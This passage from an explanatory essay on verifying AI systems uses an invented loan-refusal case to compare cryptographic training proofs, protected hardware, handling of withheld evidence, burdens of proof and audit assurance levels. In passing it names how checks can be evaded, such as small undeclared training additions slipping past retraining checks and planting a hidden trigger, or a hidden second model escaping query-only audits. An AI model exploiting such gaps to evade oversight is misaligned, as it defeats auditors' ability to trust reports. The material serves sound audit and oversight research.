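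ZKAudit can also compare two versions of a model, such as one trained with postcodes and one without. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues estimate that such a comparison would cost $8,456 for a small model that recommends films, and contrast this with an average of $13 million for the financial audit of a large American company. This contrast makes their method look better than it should, because a financial audit covers a whole company. They also note that ZKAudit reveals the model's architecture and doesn't protect against data tampering. If the collections department had rounded the incomes before the lender committed to the table, every proof would still be valid.

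Choi and colleagues rely on statistical evidence instead, and give the verifier everything: data, code and checkpoints. The trainer first has to derive the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data, from the data themselves:

*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₙ) ∘ *r*)

*H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the training records, ∘ joins strings, and *r* is a short random number that lets the trainer repeat an experiment with another seed. Changing one record changes the whole order, so a dishonest trainer can't easily construct a second, more acceptable dataset that would have produced the same weights.

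The verifier next checks whether each checkpoint has memorised the data that the trainer claims to have just used. A checkpoint's memorisation of a record *d* is its average error on unseen records minus its error on *d*. This value should jump at the first checkpoint after training on *d*. In tests with GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, and with larger models, average memorisation peaked at that checkpoint. Checkpoints that the researchers made by blending two others did not show this pattern.

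The memorisation test can't reveal extra data that the trainer never mentions, because the verifier doesn't know which data to test. Retraining part of the run can reveal such data, and it exposed an addition of 5% undeclared computer code to one stretch of training. However, the verifier has to pick the right stretch to retrain, and the method would miss modest additions in a few places, which could be enough to plant a hidden trigger.

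The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the data are generated during training. Graders accidentally read OpenAI's reasoning traces at this stage, so an assessor couldn't use the method to confirm a company's claim that no grader had read its models' traces.

### Larger models and protected hardware

*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) observes that most research in this field concerns proofs of single outputs. Proving training is still much harder because training takes far longer, is often randomised and involves far more computation, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by leaving training out of the proof. The provider commits to a finished language model before the auditor chooses the test texts, so the provider can't adjust the model to the test. The provider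 then proves how well the model predicts those texts.

The auditor could run a paired test without seeing the model, by using two sets of loan applications that differ only in their postcodes and asking for the difference in how strongly the model predicts the word "refuse". The estimated proving time was 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. These figures are sums of separate timings measured on artificial numbers, and Liang and colleagues did not report a timing for one complete proof. The result also does not show which data the provider used in training.

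Protected hardware can already run whole models. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or alter. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) use one to run audits. The provider sends in its model and the auditor sends in tests, both encrypted. The processor runs the tests and signs a statement that links the result to the fingerprints of the model and the tests. Customers can later check that an answer came from the same model. With such a statement attached, the refusal letter would show which model had processed the form, but not what the lender did with the score.

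The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed version on a graphics processor, and each token cost about 48 times as much. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, but that matches the figure for an ordinary processor without the protection.) Schnabl and colleagues expect newer hardware to reduce the extra cost to about five times. Everyone still has to trust the manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack processors with this kind of protection.

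| Work | What it supports | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | The provider calculated a LIME explanation from the committed model | Two layers of 16 units | Up to 1.5 minutes to prove for standard LIME; 0.12 seconds to check |
| Waiwitlikhit and colleagues | Committed data produced the model, which gives a certain answer to an audit question | 3.5 million weights | $108 to audit a set of about 1,000 flower photographs |
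| Choi and colleagues | The declared data produced the model | 1 billion weights | From 1.3% of the original training computation, plus any retraining |
| Schnabl and colleagues | A particular model produced a test result or an answer | 8 billion weights | $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12 |
| Liang and colleagues | A committed model achieves a certain score on the auditor's texts | 13 billion weights (estimated) | 131 seconds to prove, after a single commitment that takes about half an hour |

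A loan model is small enough for any of these methods, but if an assessor can get the files, the ordinary checks are usually less work. Cryptography is more useful when the lender has a good reason to keep the files secret, or when thousands of applicants each want to check their own letter.

### Evidence the lender keeps back

Suppose the lender says that it tested its model for postcode effects before launch and found none, but won't release the test. Shlegeris of Redwood Research faced the same problem with OpenAI's account of its grading errors, and describes three ways to treat undisclosed evidence. A reviewer can assume the best, that the missing details support the company; ignore undefended claims and judge only by what the company has shown; or assume the worst and ask whether the evidence would still be convincing if the company had selected it to persuade.

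If he assumed the best, OpenAI's account looked very reasonable. If he ignored claims that came without evidence, it looked somewhat worse, and if he assumed the worst, it was "absolutely not convincing". His review came closest to ignoring the unsupported claims. He also asked for the missing information, and OpenAI added answers to his most important questions.

For the refusal letter, assuming the best would defeat the purpose of the audit, because the assessor is supposed to check the lender's word. Ignoring the unreleased test is a sensible default, which means treating the claim as if the lender had never made it, rather than as false. Assuming the worst is fair when the lender could easily have shown the test in a secure room and gives no good reason for refusing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences from unjustified refusals, as existing standards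 for financial audits allow, with arbitration if the two sides disagree. The assessor should say in the report which treatment applies to each missing item, because readers can't work this out from the conclusion.

### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur show how the starting presumption affects what a company discloses. They write the rule being tested as a function *g*, and a system *f* complies if *g*(*f*) ≤ 0. For the lender, *g* could be the share of applicants whose decision depends on their postcode, minus a tolerance of 1%. An auditor who presumes compliance assumes *g*(*f*) ≤ 0 unless there is strong evidence against it, while one who presumes non-compliance assumes *g*(*f*) > 0 and needs strong evidence to clear the lender.

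The same results can then lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose the assessor tests 100 pairs and no decision changes. An auditor who presumes compliance has no reason to reject that presumption, so the lender passes. But by the 3/*n* bound, 100 unchanged pairs rule out only shares of changed decisions above about 3%, so an auditor who presumes non-compliance needs about 300 unchanged pairs to clear the lender. The lender therefore does best to allow as few tests as possible if the auditor presumes compliance, while an honest lender wants the assessor to run all 300 if the auditor presumes non-compliance.

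Cen and Alur don't favour one presumption for every case. The lender should bear the burden of proving that the letter is true, because it made the claim and holds the evidence. There is a stronger case for presuming compliance when deciding whether to punish the lender for discrimination. Under that presumption, with 100 pairs and a 5% limit on false alarms, the assessor would need at least four changed decisions to find a breach.

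The assessor also has to report how many tests they ran. A 5% risk of a false alarm is reasonable for a single test, but an assessor who runs 20 such independent tests on a blameless lender has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Cen and Alur warn that auditing repeatedly or against several criteria creates this problem, and that reusing the same data also invalidates the usual statistical guarantees.

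### Levels of assurance

Statistical significance accounts for the risk of sampling error, but not the risk that the lender supplied the wrong model or hid a second one. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels address that risk.

| Level | Time and cost | Basis of the conclusion | What the audit could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries and selected documents; much of the company's account taken on trust | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice |
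| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Direct evidence, with some internal access, interviews and a check that the audited model is the deployed one | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample |
| 3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access and continuous monitoring, with cryptographic records of training | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
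| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Attested hardware, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels measure how sure the auditor is, not how well the company behaves, so an auditor could conclude at the third level that a company's safeguards are very poor. An assessor of the refusal letter could use the same scale. An assessor who only sent queries, however many, would be at the first level, because they would have only the lender's word that the system that answered was the one that refused the applicant.

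Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the facts behind them change. A finding that the lender's letters are generally accurate holds only for the model and settings the assessor examined, although a finding about one past letter remains valid. The report should list fingerprints of both the model and the settings, so anyone can tell when the general finding is out of date.

### Three findings on the same letter

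The following findings concern the applicant whom the lender refused after deducting 40 points for the postcode. The details are invented. An assessor who could only send queries might write:

> The lender's system refused the applicant's form again, but approved it with a postcode from another district. A letter that gave only low income as the reason would therefore be false for the system as it works today. Of 1,000 other pairs of forms that differed only in postcode, 20 received different decisions. For applicants like those in the sample, the true rate probably lies between 1.2% and 3.1%. The assessor did not establish what causes this effect, whether anyone intended it, or whether the same system refused the applicant in March. The lender refused to provide its code, settings and logs, which it called trade secrets, and did not reply to an offer to inspect them on its premises. The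 assessor gave no weight to the lender's statement that it does not use postcodes.

An assessor who could also inspect the code, settings and model in a secure room might write:

> The files match the fingerprints of those the lender lodged with its supervisor in January, and they reproduce the scores in 200 past cases the assessor chose. The model gave the applicant 625 points, enough for approval, but a separate rule then deducted 40 points for the postcode, which caused the refusal. The letter gives a false reason because the program that writes the letters ignores this rule, so other applicants refused because of the rule will also have received false reasons. The assessor did not establish who wrote the list of districts, whether repayment records justify it, or whether the lender's branches use other software. The lender refused to show its loan records, citing borrowers' privacy. It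 ran the assessor's program on them itself and reported more defaults in the listed districts. The assessor could not confirm which records the lender had used and has not relied on this result.

An assessor who also had the loan records and could question staff might write:

> Borrowers in the listed districts repaid as often as others with similar incomes. The lender's earlier result covered only loans made before 2020. An email from the week the rule first appeared shows that a sales manager requested it to reduce applications from districts where the lender had closed branches. The programmer who added the rule confirmed this. The assessor did not establish whether the manager knew that the list would affect some ethnic groups more than others, and cannot rule out that several employees altered the records together. The lender refused to hand over letters from its lawyers because they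 are legally privileged. The assessor accepts this reason and draws no inference from the refusal.
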